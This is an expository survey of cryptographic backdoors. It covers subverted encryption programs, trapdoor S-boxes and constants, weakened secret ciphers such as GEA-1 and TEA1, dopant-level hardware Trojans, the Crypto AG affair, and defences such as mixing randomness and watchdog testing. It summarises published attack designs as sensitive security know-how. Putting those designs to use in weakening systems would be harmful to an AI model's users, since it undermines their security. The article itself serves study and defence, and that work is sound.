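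Longer keys offer limited protection. Leaking a 256-bit key takes about 1,570 ciphertexts on average, compared with 695 for a 128-bit key. But GCM also computes a secret internal value that is always 128 bits long, and the program can leak this value instead. An attacker who knows it can alter the unencrypted data sent with a message and keep the authentication tag valid. If he can then get the receiver to decrypt the altered version and show him the result, he can read the message.

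### Protocols and stolen keys

Encryption is only one part of a protocol, and Bellare and colleagues warn that the other parts give an attacker more opportunities. For example, a program could hide the coming session key in a nonce it sends while setting up the connection. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo list studies in which researchers carried out such attacks on TLS, SSH, the VPN protocol WireGuard and the messaging protocol Signal to show that the danger is practical.

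Deterministic encryption alone can't protect these protocols. The two sides regularly agree on fresh keys so that a thief who steals one key can't read everything else. To do this, both sides need random secrets, as in the Diffie–Hellman exchange that Young and Yung attacked, and a substituted program can hide a leak in those secrets.

The same conflict arises within encryption. Colombo and Vizár (2025), in *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who both replaces the program and steals key material from the device, for example with spyware. Earlier work had found defences against each attack alone. Colombo and Vizár prove that no encryption scheme can withstand both together without outside help, and they describe a realistic attack.

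It is hard to defend against both key theft and substituted programs, as one known defence against theft shows. The user's key is so long that spyware can't send all of it out unnoticed, and the program encrypts each message with a short key computed from randomly chosen parts of the long one. If spyware could predict which parts would be chosen, it could compute the short key for a future message and send out only that. The choice therefore has to be random, but the user can't trust a substituted program to make it randomly.

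Colombo and Vizár take the randomness from an external source whose output the user can verify, and prove that their construction then resists both attacks. This moves the problem to the external source, much as reverse firewalls and watchdogs move it to a trusted device or tester.

### Steganography and anamorphic encryption

Steganography means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one so that nobody suspects it exists. A substituted encryption program similarly hides information inside ciphertexts. Sebastian Berndt and Maciej Liskiewicz proved in 2017 that the two problems are equivalent, in the sense that a successful algorithm-substitution attack yields a secure steganographic system for certain channels, and vice versa. An encryption scheme with unique ciphertexts corresponds to a channel in which the sender has only one choice of what to send, which leaves no room for a hidden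 message.

In anamorphic encryption, users apply the same mechanism to hide their own messages from a government that forces them to hand over their keys. The sender and recipient secretly share a second key. The sender keeps encrypting a harmless message until F, computed on the ciphertext with the second key, returns the next bit of the real message. When the government decrypts the ciphertext with the surrendered key, it finds only the harmless message.

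The censor is then in the same position as the tester in the detection game, who knows the user's key but not the other key. The proof that users can't detect a substituted program therefore also shows that the censor can't detect the hidden message. Carnemolla and Di Raimondo credit a 2023 paper by Yi Wang, Rongmao Chen, Xinyi Huang and Moti Yung with proving a close link between anamorphic encryption and algorithm-substitution attacks.

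The channel is as slow as Simmons's narrow one. It carries one bit per ciphertext, so a hidden message of ten characters, or 80 bits, takes 80 ciphertexts. A standard that required unique ciphertexts to stop substituted programs would also close this channel to citizens.

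## Ciphers and hash functions with hidden structure

If the designer hid a backdoor in the published algorithm itself, every correct implementation contains it, so comparing a program's output with an honest program's does not reveal it.

Such a backdoor is harder to build than a rigged program. A block cipher uses no random values that could hide a message, and other cryptographers can study its specification for years.

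### Tables and constants

Most block ciphers encrypt by repeating a simple round, 10 to 14 times in AES. A typical round mixes in part of the key, replaces small groups of bits using a lookup table called an S-box (short for substitution box), and then spreads the changes across the whole block. Without the S-box, the cipher would be a set of linear equations, which anyone could solve from a few known messages. Many ciphers and hash functions also mix a fixed number, called a round constant, into each round so that the rounds aren't alike.

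Outsiders can't easily tell whether a designer chose the tables and constants in a cipher or hash function at random or for a hidden purpose. This has raised suspicions since the 1970s, when the US government published the cipher DES without explaining how its designers had chosen its substitution tables, called S-boxes.

To avoid suspicion, many designers use "nothing up my sleeve" numbers, which come from a source they couldn't have rigged. SHA-1, a hash function that the NSA designed and NIST standardised in 1995, takes its four constants from the square roots of 2, 3, 5 and 10. The first is √2 × 2^30, rounded down, which is 5a827999 in base 16.

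In *The MALICIOUS Framework*, Peyrin and Wang distinguish undetectability from undiscoverability and untraceability. A backdoor is undiscoverable if outsiders can't find the secret even when they know what kind of backdoor to look for, and untraceable if an attack that uses it doesn't reveal the secret.

### A pattern in the S-boxes

*A Family of Trapdoor Ciphers* (Rijmen and Preneel, 1997) describes how to hide a simple pattern in large S-boxes. An S-box that turns 8 bits into 64 is a table with 256 rows and 64 columns. The designer secretly picks a set of columns, then fills all 64 columns at random except one in this set. She fills that last column so that the secret columns together contain an even number of ones in nearly every row, for example in 31 out of 32.

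Rijmen and Preneel studied ciphers that include variants of CAST, whose round function combines the outputs of four S-boxes by exclusive-or. If all four S-boxes have the same secret columns, their combined output also has an even number of ones in those positions about 89% of the time, whatever the key. In linear cryptanalysis, an attacker uses this kind of bias to test guesses about the key. For a 16-round cipher with 80-bit blocks, they estimated that the designer could recover the keys of the first and last rounds from about 875 known plaintexts.

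An outsider who tried every set of columns would have to check 2^64 sets. Rijmen and Preneel added that finding such a pattern in noisy data is probably a hard problem in general, though they warned that particular cases might be easier.

In *Cryptanalysis of Rijmen-Preneel Trapdoor Ciphers*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (1998) showed that an outsider can detect the backdoor in these ciphers, find its secret, and use it just as the designer would. They treated each row as a linear equation for the secret columns, picked 64 rows at random, and solved the equations. This gives the right answer if all 64 rows follow the pattern, which happens with probability (31/32)^64, or about 13%. The probability that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is nearly 99%.

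The designer could add more exceptions to make a lucky choice of rows less likely, but that also weakens the bias she needs. With 64 columns, reducing the probability of a lucky choice to 2^−64 would require the pattern to hold in only half the rows, as it would by chance. Wu and colleagues also considered larger tables, up to 128 megabytes in total. In every case that resisted their attack, the designer herself would have needed at least 2^64 known plaintexts.

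Other designers hid a partition instead of a bias. In BEA-1, an AES-like cipher that Arnaud Bannier and Eric Filiol published in 2017, the possible blocks fall into secret groups, and encryption tends to keep the members of a group together. Someone who knows the groups can check a guess about part of the key by undoing the last round of encryption and seeing whether the groups reappear. An outsider who worked out the groups could do the same, and Peyrin and Wang note that nobody has given an explicit estimate of how hard the groups are to find. A 1999 cipher of this type let its designer find the key with 2^41 computations, but the designer acknowledged that others could detect the backdoor.

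### SHA-1 with different constants

A hash function lets a computer check that nobody has altered a file. This check fails if an attacker can produce a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same hash. If one file is harmless and the other malicious, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the malicious one. In 2014, the Malicious SHA-1 project of Ange Albertini and colleagues produced collisions for versions of SHA-1 that differed from the standard only in their constants.

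SHA-1 processes a message in 64-byte blocks. Each block goes through four rounds of 20 steps, and each round has its own 32-bit constant. In the known attacks, the attacker looks for two slightly different blocks for which the later steps cancel the difference. An attacker who gets through the second round but fails in the third has to start again, whereas a designer, who chooses the constants, can keep the same blocks and try another constant for the third round.

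In the attack, the difference behaves as required in the second round with probability 2^−40. There are 2^32 possible constants, so about one pair of blocks in 256 has a constant that works. The probability is the same for the third round, so the whole search takes about 2^48 computations. With fixed constants, the same approach would take about 2^95.

One pair of colliding blocks is enough to make any number of colliding files. SHA-1 is in the same internal state after either block, so the hashes stay equal if the rest of both files is identical. The designer puts two pictures into the shared part, and the first block determines which one the viewer displays. This method worked for JPEG images, compressed archives and shell scripts. It didn't work for ordinary Windows, Linux or Mac programs, whose formats require fixed values in places where the blocks had to differ.

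Anyone can see that the altered constants aren't square roots, but this doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because some makers of closed systems customise standard algorithms for each customer. Finding the colliding blocks is as hard as finding a collision in the original SHA-1, which researchers first managed in 2017. Once the designer has used the backdoor, though, anyone who has both files can copy their first blocks to make new colliding pairs.

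Jean-Philippe Aumasson, a member of the project, had already built a backdoored version of BLAKE, a finalist in the competition to choose SHA-3. He observed in *Eve's SHA3 candidate* that such a backdoor can be at least as hard to find as the hash function is to break.

### Hiding the secret behind a hash function

In 2020 Peyrin and Wang applied the same idea to tweakable block ciphers, which take a public input, the tweak, in addition to the key and the message. Disk encryption, for example, can use the position on the disk as a tweak, so that identical data is encrypted differently in different places.

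Beierle, Beyne and colleagues describe a simplified version in *Constructing and Deconstructing Intentional Weaknesses in Symmetric Ciphers*. The cipher computes a hash of the tweak and compares it with a number s in the specification. If they differ, the cipher encrypts normally. If they match, it outputs the exclusive-or of the message and the key, so anyone who knows the message can calculate the key. A designer who picked a tweak first and set s to its hash can use this backdoor. If she picked s at random, she doesn't know a matching tweak either. Other people can see how the backdoor would work but can't tell whether the designer is able to use it. Users of Dual EC had the same doubt about its points.

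Few people would adopt a cipher with such an odd clause, so Peyrin and Wang built LowMC-M, which looks more natural. It is based on LowMC, which sends only some of the bits through S-boxes in each round. The other bits undergo only linear operations, so the difference between two blocks passes through them predictably.

The designer picks two secret tweaks and hashes each into a series of numbers, one for the cipher to mix into the block in each round. She then chooses the linear operations so that whenever the difference between two blocks would reach an S-box, the difference between the two tweaks' numbers cancels it. Ordinary LowMC also uses random-looking linear operations, so hers don't stand out.

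To recover a key, she needs the encryptions of a few chosen messages under these tweaks. She knows the difference between two blocks until just before the last round, and she uses the ciphertexts to work out the key bits used in that round. Further pairs of tweaks reveal the key bits of earlier rounds. With ten 3-bit S-boxes per round, each pair gives 30 bits, so five pairs are enough for a 128-bit key.

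An outsider who knows the right difference still has to find two tweaks whose hashes differ in exactly that way, which is about as hard as finding a collision. Peyrin and Wang therefore claim the backdoor is undetectable and undiscoverable. They don't claim it is untraceable, because anyone who records the designer's tweaks can use them too.

LowMC-M turned out to be weaker than its designers claimed. In *Cryptanalysis of Full LowMC and LowMC-M with Algebraic Techniques*, Liu, Isobe and Meier attacked seven versions of the cipher without finding the backdoor. Their attacks use up to 2^64 chosen messages, the most that the designers allow under one key. The backdoor's secret remains as hard to find as before, but outsiders can break the cipher without it, so the designer no longer has exclusive access. More rounds would probably fix this, but would make the cipher slower.

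LowMC is an unusual cipher, so a suspicious user might refuse it. Beierle and colleagues therefore applied the method to AES. They kept its round function and changed only how the cipher mixes in the key and the tweak. For one secret tweak, blocks with a certain structure keep that structure from round to round, which lets the designer recover the key in practice.

These designs avoid a problem that Rijmen and Preneel faced. Their backdoor was supposed to work on any known plaintexts, and they noted that this would turn the cipher into a public-key system. Bob could publish his S-boxes, Alice could encrypt with a random key, and only Bob could recover that key from her ciphertexts. A secure backdoor would therefore be a new form of public-key encryption, which is very hard to invent. The LowMC-M backdoor requires encryptions under tweaks that Alice doesn't know, so it doesn't give Bob a public-key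 system. A good hash function is enough to hide the secret. However, the designer has to get the user's device to accept her tweaks.

### The Russian S-box

Russia's two newest symmetric standards, the hash function Streebog and the block cipher Kuznyechik, share an S-box that replaces each byte with another. The standards give it as a table of 256 numbers, with no explanation of where the numbers came from. In *The Secret Structure of the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznechik and Stribob*, Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko (2015) found that a combination of smaller operations reproduces the table. Their version was much more efficient in hardware, but they found the choice of operations puzzling.

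Two of them later found a second description that looked completely different. Then Perrin (2019), in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, found a third, simpler one, and concluded that the designers must have used it on purpose. He calls this type of S-box a TKlog.

The structure comes from a way of adding and multiplying bytes that also appears in AES. Under these rules, 16 of the 256 bytes form a smaller number system. Multiplying its 15 nonzero members by a fixed nonzero byte gives a group of 15 bytes, and adding a fixed byte to all 16 members gives a group of 16. Multiplication divides the nonzero bytes into 17 groups. The S-box sends each of these, except the group of the small system's own nonzero members, into a single group formed by addition.

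There are 256!, or about 2^1,684, ways to arrange 256 bytes in a table. Fewer than 2^83 of these tables are TKlogs, based on the number of free choices in the definition. The probability that a randomly chosen table is a TKlog is therefore about 2^−1,601.

The designers' side denies any such intent. A memo submitted to an ISO/IEC standards group lists the properties the S-box had to have, such as resisting known attacks and mapping no byte to itself. It says that "no secret structure was enforced" and that any table has many possible representations. *New Results on the Russian S-box* (Perrin, 2019) says that the designers claimed to have generated the S-box at random.

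The structure is almost certainly deliberate. Someone who looks for patterns long enough will find some, but even if Perrin would have been equally impressed by any of 2^100 other families of the same size, the chance that a random table belonged to at least one of them would be below 2^−1,500. Selecting random tables for good properties doesn't explain the structure either. No computer could have tried more than perhaps 2^80 tables, which would raise the probability of ever finding a TKlog to at most 2^−1,521.

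This doesn't show that it is a backdoor. The AES S-box also has a simple algebraic structure, but its designers published it. The unexplained S-boxes of DES turned out to protect it against a kind of attack that academic researchers discovered only later. The Russian designers may have wanted a compact circuit or had some other harmless reason, but their denial makes the case suspicious.

Perrin's finding resembles partition backdoors such as BEA-1's, which also depend on S-boxes that keep groups of values together. For those backdoors to work, however, the groups must also survive the mixing between S-boxes. Nobody has published a way to make this happen in the Russian standards, and outsiders don't know whether the hidden structure is useful to anybody. Perrin (2019) told an internet standards mailing list that he had no attack, but he urged caution about using the two algorithms.

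### Secret ciphers with short effective keys

A designer who keeps the algorithm secret can use cruder methods. Young and Yung designed their 1998 Monkey cipher for sealed devices whose owners never see the specification. It leaks one bit of the key in each encrypted block, provided the designer knows one particular bit of the message. Such a bit is easy to find in plain English text, because the first bit of every byte is normally 0.

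GEA-1, a cipher for mobile data that a European standards group designed in 1998, is a real example of a secret algorithm with a hidden weakness. It has a 64-bit key, but researchers reported in 2021 that it offers only 40 bits of security. The cipher scrambles the key into a 64-bit string and uses that string to fill three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits. Each register on its own can reach every state except all zeros. But the shortest and longest registers, which together hold 64 bits, can reach only 2^40 combinations of states.

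An attacker can therefore prepare a table for the middle register and then try the 2^40 combinations of the other two. The table has 2^32 entries and takes up 44.5 GiB. A later attack needs only 4 MiB of memory.

GEA-1's 24-bit loss is very unlikely to be an accident. In about a million trials with random registers, Beierle and colleagues never saw a loss of more than 11 bits. They estimate that finding registers like GEA-1's by trial and error would have taken about 2^47 attempts, too many to be practical in 1998.

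Beierle and colleagues also worked out how the designers could have built in the weakness. GEA-1 feeds the same 64-bit string into each register from a different starting point, which makes the weakness possible even though it looks like a precaution. The researchers started from the overlap they wanted and searched for registers that would produce it. They had to check only 2^16 candidates, and 48 of them worked, including the one in GEA-1. Their method could also have reduced the security to 38 bits, so GEA-1's 40-bit level suggests the designers were aiming for that number, probably to satisfy export rules.

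TETRA, a radio standard used by police forces and other emergency services, had a similar problem. In 2023 the Dutch security company Midnight Blue published its analysis of TEA1, one of TETRA's secret ciphers, which it had extracted from a radio. TEA1 takes an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before encrypting. A program that tests a hundred million keys per second would try every 32-bit key in 43 seconds. ETSI, the European body responsible for the standard, rejected the word "backdoor" and said export controls had determined the cipher's strength. In 2025 Midnight Blue reported that a product that adds end-to-end encryption to TETRA radios reduced a 128-bit AES key to 56 bits.

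Neither GEA-1 nor TEA1 contains a secret that only the designer knows. Anyone with the specification and enough skill can find and exploit the weakness, so exclusive access lasts only as long as the algorithm stays secret.

### Constants that only look innocent

A "nothing up my sleeve" number is convincing only if the designer had few alternatives. In *How to Manipulate Curve Standards* (2014), Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and six co-authors showed that designers usually have many. Some standards compute the coefficient of an elliptic curve by hashing a seed, so that nobody can choose it directly, but a designer can still try one seed after another. If one curve in a million had a weakness known only to her, she would need about a million tries to find one.

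Requiring a natural seed, such as the digits of a famous constant, doesn't fully solve the problem. The designer still decides which constant to use, how many digits to take, how to write them in binary, which hash function to apply, and what to do if the first curve is unsuitable. With ten plausible options for each decision, she has 100,000 curves to choose from.

To demonstrate this, the eight researchers used a reasonable-looking procedure to derive a 224-bit curve from the cosine of 1. In base 16, its coefficient contains the digits BADA55, which would happen by chance about once in 330,000 curves. A designer could select for a secret weakness in the same way, although these digits are harmless and the example doesn't show that any standard curve is weak. The Malicious SHA-1 project likewise warns that natural constants don't rule out a backdoor, because a designer can also adjust an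 algorithm's operations and other parameters.

A prime number can hide a backdoor too. To break Diffie–Hellman or the DSA, an attacker can compute discrete logarithms modulo the prime p with the number field sieve, the best known method for large primes. The sieve uses two polynomials that share a root modulo p, and it runs much faster if their coefficients are small. For most primes, no such pair with very small coefficients exists. But a designer can choose the polynomials first and calculate p from them. An outsider who sees only p has no known practical way to recover them.

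Joshua Fried, Pierrick Gaudry, Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé did this in 2016 with a 1,024-bit prime that met the usual recommendations for the DSA. They used the hidden polynomials to compute a discrete logarithm in a little over two months on a university cluster. Most of this work has to be done only once per prime, and many servers can share a prime. The backdoor appears to be undetectable and undiscoverable, and the designer can use it just by listening to ordinary traffic.

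A published seed protects much better here than it does for curves. Primes with this property are so rare that a designer who had to generate p by hashing seeds would never find one, however many seeds she tried. The DSA standard includes such a procedure, but not every published prime comes with a seed. RFC 5114, an internet specification from 2008, recommends a 1,024-bit prime without explaining where it came from.

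## Random number generators and cipher machines altered in hardware

Even when a cipher is published and anyone can study it, few people can check the chip that runs it. Most companies that design chips send their layout files to an outside factory, called a foundry. Someone who alters the files on the way there, or who works inside the foundry, can make a malicious change to the chip, known as a hardware Trojan. Because the change isn't in the original design or the software, reviewing the design won't reveal it and a software update can't remove it.

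To inspect the chip itself, an engineer has to grind or etch it down and photograph it with a scanning electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so she can check only a few samples and has to assume the rest are the same. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods which leave the chip intact either need a particle accelerator or show too little detail.

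### Transistors with the wrong doping

A transistor works because its silicon contains small amounts of other elements, called dopants, which are either n-type or p-type. The foundry applies each type through its own mask. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) showed how to sabotage a circuit by swapping the two types in a few places, without adding or moving any wires or transistors.

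Their simplest example is an inverter, a circuit that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. It has two transistors. When the input is 0, the first connects the output to the supply voltage, which stands for 1. When the input is 1, the second connects the output to ground, which stands for 0. The wrong dopant turns the first transistor into a permanent connection to the supply voltage. The wrong dopant at one contact of the second transistor cuts the output off from ground. The inverter now outputs 1 whatever its input, but its wiring looks the same as before.

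They applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. In that generator, a physical noise source supplies seeds to a final stage that holds two 128-bit numbers, a key K and a counter c. For each output, this stage adds 1 to c and encrypts the result with AES:

r = AES_K(c).

It then uses two further encryptions to change K and c, and it regularly mixes in new seeds.

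The Trojan fixes all 128 bits of K and all but n bits of c at values that the saboteur chose. The saboteur has to alter only four of the 32 transistors in each circuit that stores one of these bits. The noise source still works, but only n of its bits reach the output. Becker and colleagues tested n = 32, which leaves about four billion possible outputs instead of 2^128, few enough for the saboteur to try them all on a laptop. Outsiders who don't know the fixed values can't do this, for the same reason that they can't predict the counter-based chip's output.

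### Why the tests still passed

Each time the power comes on, Intel's design tests itself by feeding a known sequence into the generator and comparing a 32-bit checksum of four outputs with a stored value. A saboteur could disable the error signal, but a self-test that never found a manufacturing fault would look suspicious. Becker and colleagues instead suggest choosing the fixed values so that the altered generator gives the right checksum and the self-test still catches ordinary faults. A random choice gives the right checksum with probability 2^−32, so a few billion simulated attempts are enough.

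A longer checksum would make this harder. The foundry's customers also can't use the usual test connections, because Intel left them out so that attackers couldn't read the generator's state through them.

The altered generator with n = 32 also passed NIST's suite of statistical tests for random numbers. AES output looks random even when the inputs differ in only a few bits, and the suite checks for general patterns such as too many ones.

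A test designed for this Trojan would do much better. Because the generator has only 2^32 possible outputs, a 128-bit block should repeat after about 80,000 outputs, or 1.3 megabytes, whereas an unmodified generator would practically never repeat one. The saboteur can leave more bits free, but then she has more values to search. With n = 64, a tester would need about 86 gigabytes to see a repeat, while the saboteur would have to try up to 2^64 values, which would take about seven months at a trillion a second. The Trojan therefore passes the standard tests, but some efficient black-box tests can detect it.

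Becker and colleagues also designed a Trojan that leaves every output correct. They started from an AES circuit that uses a random bit to disguise its power consumption, which is meant to stop attackers from working out the key by measuring the current. Changing the doping in two gates made the circuit draw extra current for certain secret values, whatever the random bit was. Power consumption predicted from the correct key had a correlation of up to 0.9971 with simulated measurements. Testing the chip's outputs can't reveal the Trojan, but someone who measures its power consumption and knows what to look for could find it.

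Becker and colleagues did all of this in layouts and simulations, not on an Intel processor. Their work is not evidence that Intel's generator contains a backdoor. The doping method was realistic, though, since companies already used a very similar one in commercial chips to stop competitors from copying their circuits.

### Making dopants visible

Becker and colleagues believed that microscopes couldn't reveal the swapped dopants in a large chip. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an electron microscope can reveal them. They used a real chip whose designers had given cells the same wiring but different doping to protect against copying.

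The microscope fires electrons at the chip and measures how many come out. At suitable settings, more come out than go in, so the surface becomes positively charged. A contact that is well connected to the silicon below draws replacement electrons from it, stays at a low voltage and looks bright. A poorly connected contact charges up, pulls some of the escaping electrons back and looks dark. The dopants determine which paths are open, and therefore how bright each contact looks. Sugawara and colleagues could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon this way. An ordinary optical microscope showed almost no difference between them.

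This inspection also requires images of the layer with the electrical contacts. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that 77 images would cover a small AES circuit at low magnification. Distinguishing all four combinations takes four times the magnification and therefore up to 16 times as many images, or about 1,200.

The cheaper, lower-magnification images might be enough to detect Becker's random number Trojan. In them, the contacts of normal p-type transistors looked white and all others looked black, and fixing a stored bit always puts the wrong dopant into at least one p-type transistor. But the test chip was made with a 180-nanometre process, much coarser than the 45-nanometre circuits Becker and colleagues worked with. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues still expected dopant imaging of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult.

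### Comparing chips with their design files

Many Trojans change more than the doping. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 experiment by Endres Puschner and colleagues, who looked for altered standard cells, the small ready-made circuits (such as inverters) that designers assemble into a chip. The team had four chips from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre generations. Since they couldn't alter the finished chips, one member secretly changed the design files, and the others looked for mismatches between the files and photographs of the chips.

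They found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, few enough for people to check by hand.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the photographs with new software that finds the bright dots where vertical metal connections meet a cell and compares their positions with the typical pattern for that type of cell. They tested it on the 24 changes that had replaced one standard cell with another, six in each generation.

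| Generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method detected every alteration, but bright spots in the 65-nanometre photographs caused thousands of false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues write that the method reduced false alarms in three of the four chip generations, but their figures show a reduction in only two.

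The method caught all 24 of these changes, but it might miss those of a careful saboteur, because Puschner's team had not picked replacements for their resemblance to the originals. Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cells that have the same width but do different things, and scored each pair by the share of dots that match. In three of the four generations, at least one pair matched completely, and the 28-nanometre generation had five such pairs. In most of these pairs, the two cells do exactly opposite things. For example, an inverter can look the same as a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. Cleaner photographs of the same kind would not distinguish such cells, because their dots are in the same places.

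To show what a saboteur could do with such pairs, they changed the design of Ibex, an open-source processor. In the 28-nanometre version, replacing two inverters with buffers, or the reverse, made the permission check for protected operations always pass. Any program could then read secret keys from protected memory. They didn't manufacture the altered processor. Its owner would notice the fault as soon as an unauthorised program performed a protected operation. A Trojan that activates only on a secret input would avoid this problem but require more changes.

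Their 65-nanometre version, with three replacements, is easier to detect than they suggest. For the hardest pair of this type with enough examples to test, their software missed about half of the replacements. If the misses are independent, it would miss all three only about one time in eight. The inspector would still have to pick out the real alarms from thousands of false ones.

To keep look-alike cells out of a chip's design, Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical 28-nanometre pairs. This increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power consumption by only 0.022%. A saboteur could still insert one of the nine, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. The restriction does not protect against changes in doping, which their study leaves out.

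Other attempts to make layouts resistant to Trojans have been less successful. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

Comparing a chip with its design also requires a design that the inspector trusts. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), physical inspection without such a reference becomes subjective and prone to error. The company that designed a chip has the design files, but its customers usually don't, and the files can't help customers who distrust the designer.

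### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG, which Boris Hagelin founded in 1952, sold cipher machines to governments for decades. According to SecurityWeek, it supplied some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported that the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines.

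The reports drew on an internal American history of the operation. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, found no reason to doubt that the history was authentic, despite its errors about Switzerland. According to the history, the cooperation began in the 1950s, when Hagelin still owned the company, and Germany withdrew at the end of 1993.

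A cipher machine could be weakened without being altered. Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair* reports that Crypto AG's first machine was so good that the Americans had a special manual produced for certain customers. Customers who followed it got codes that were easy to break.

The committee confirmed that the company later exported both "strong" devices, which were secure, and "weak" ones, whose encryption an intelligence service could break with realistic effort. According to Swissinfo, Switzerland was one of the few countries that got the secure version. A customer who examined a Swiss device and found it secure therefore could not have concluded that his own was secure too.

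Agencies that had not planted the weakness could also exploit it. From autumn 1993, Swiss foreign intelligence collected technical details and customer lists so that it could read the weak devices' messages itself, and it later continued with American consent. If the devices had used a SETUP, knowing the algorithm would not have been enough to read the messages.

In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and made it put weaknesses into devices for export. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and it recommended obtaining a suspect device abroad, which took until 1982. A year later, the office's specialists reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, even though they had the device and an insider's account of what to look for. They did find that the device's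 circuits did not match the description in the user manual.

The doubts became public after Iran imprisoned Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, for nine months on suspicion of spying. He returned in January 1993, and the company dismissed him that spring. When the press reported his story, the police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two of them could describe alleged tampering. The company's ownership could be traced only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital, and the police closed the case in 1995 without finding out who the owner was.

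Swiss intelligence already knew by then that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, but it told the police that it had no sign of this. The committee concluded that the intelligence service had no right to put its own access ahead of the investigation. In 1997 the police wrote a letter at the company's request summarising their inconclusive findings, and this letter could only have helped to reassure customers.

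The committee believes that Switzerland itself never received weak devices, partly because its authorities could examine the designs and even influence them. It considers buying encryption from foreign suppliers irresponsible, because the government has no such influence over them. Most of Crypto AG's customers had no supplier whose designs they could examine or influence in this way.

### Mixing several sources of randomness

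A user who can't inspect a random number generator can at least avoid relying on it alone. Operating systems collect unpredictable data from several sources, such as the timing of key presses and disk accesses, and combine this data with the processor's random numbers.

A system would fully defeat Becker's random number Trojan by combining its own random string a with the processor's string r using exclusive-or, as long as a is random and r doesn't depend on a. If a is only partly unpredictable, mixing helps less. With 20 unknown bits in a and 32 in r, the saboteur has to try up to 2^52 combinations, which is feasible for a well-equipped agency.

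In September 2013, soon after the Snowden disclosures, a petition asked Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, to stop using the Intel processor instruction that returns random numbers. He refused, arguing that Linux mixes its output with other sources, and that even a backdoored source can only help. The developers of FreeBSD, another operating system, decided that year to stop passing the processor's numbers directly to programs and mix them first.

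Critics replied that the processor also handles the other sources, so its number r might depend on a, the value from those sources. Linux at the time added r in the last step, by exclusive-or, which made such an attack as easy as possible. If a is 1011 and a malicious processor wants the result to be 0110, it returns 1101, and the system's own randomness has no effect. Linux developers soon moved the processor's numbers to an earlier step, before further hashing.

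Hashing a and r together prevents the processor from choosing the result directly, but the processor can still influence it. Daniel Bernstein pointed out in 2014 that a malicious source with access to the other sources' outputs can try different values of r until the hash has a chosen form, as in Simmons's narrow channel. If the hashes serve as public nonces, a processor with access to a secret key can leak the key a few bits at a time.

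Bernstein concluded that a system should collect enough randomness once, when it starts, and then stretch it with a deterministic generator. A malicious source can then interfere only once instead of thousands of times. However, an attacker who copies the generator's state can predict all its later output, whereas adding fresh randomness would eventually prevent this.

A user who distrusts her processor this much may also gain little by rejecting its random number instruction, because a chip that can recognise the mixing code and compute hashes in secret could steal her keys more directly. In Dorschel's example, changing two cells exposed the processor's protected memory. Mixing is most useful against a simpler Trojan that spoils one generator and has no access to anything else. Becker's Trojan shows that this kind is easy to fit into a chip.

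A separate device is a safer second source of randomness if it can't read the computer's memory. Whichever source contributes last can still adapt its contribution to the others if it sees them. To prevent this, each source could first commit to its contribution with a hash, as the host does in the protocol for hardware wallets, though a compromised source could still fake a failure when the result doesn't help the attacker.

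## Designs that stay secure when the implementation is subverted

Mixing several sources of randomness protects a user from one bad generator, but the same supplier usually provides the rest of the product too. In *Cliptography* (2015), Russell, Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies every algorithm the user runs, including key generation, and that only the public specification is sound. They look for specifications under which the attacker cannot gain anything without risking detection.

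### Watchdogs

Their model adds a tester, called the watchdog, who runs the supplied programs as black boxes and compares them with the specification. A design is subversion-resistant if a single efficient watchdog works against every efficient attacker, meaning that either the watchdog has a noticeable chance of detecting the subversion or the attacker gains only a negligible advantage over the user. The watchdog therefore has to choose its tests without knowing what the attacker changed.

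An offline watchdog tests the programs once, before anyone uses them, as a certification laboratory does. It can check a deterministic algorithm by running it on sampled typical inputs and comparing the outputs with the specification. It can also check that random outputs are unpredictable by running the program twice and checking whether the outputs match. If the attacker can guess an output with probability one in a thousand, at least one pair of runs in a million will match on average, so several million pairs would almost certainly expose the program.

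This second check doesn't work on a device with hidden memory. The counter-based chip never repeats an output, but its maker can predict every one. Russell and colleagues therefore concentrate on programs that store nothing between runs. For programs that do store something, they let the watchdog restore an earlier state and run the program again, which would make the counter-based chip repeat itself. The owner of a sealed device usually can't restore an earlier state.

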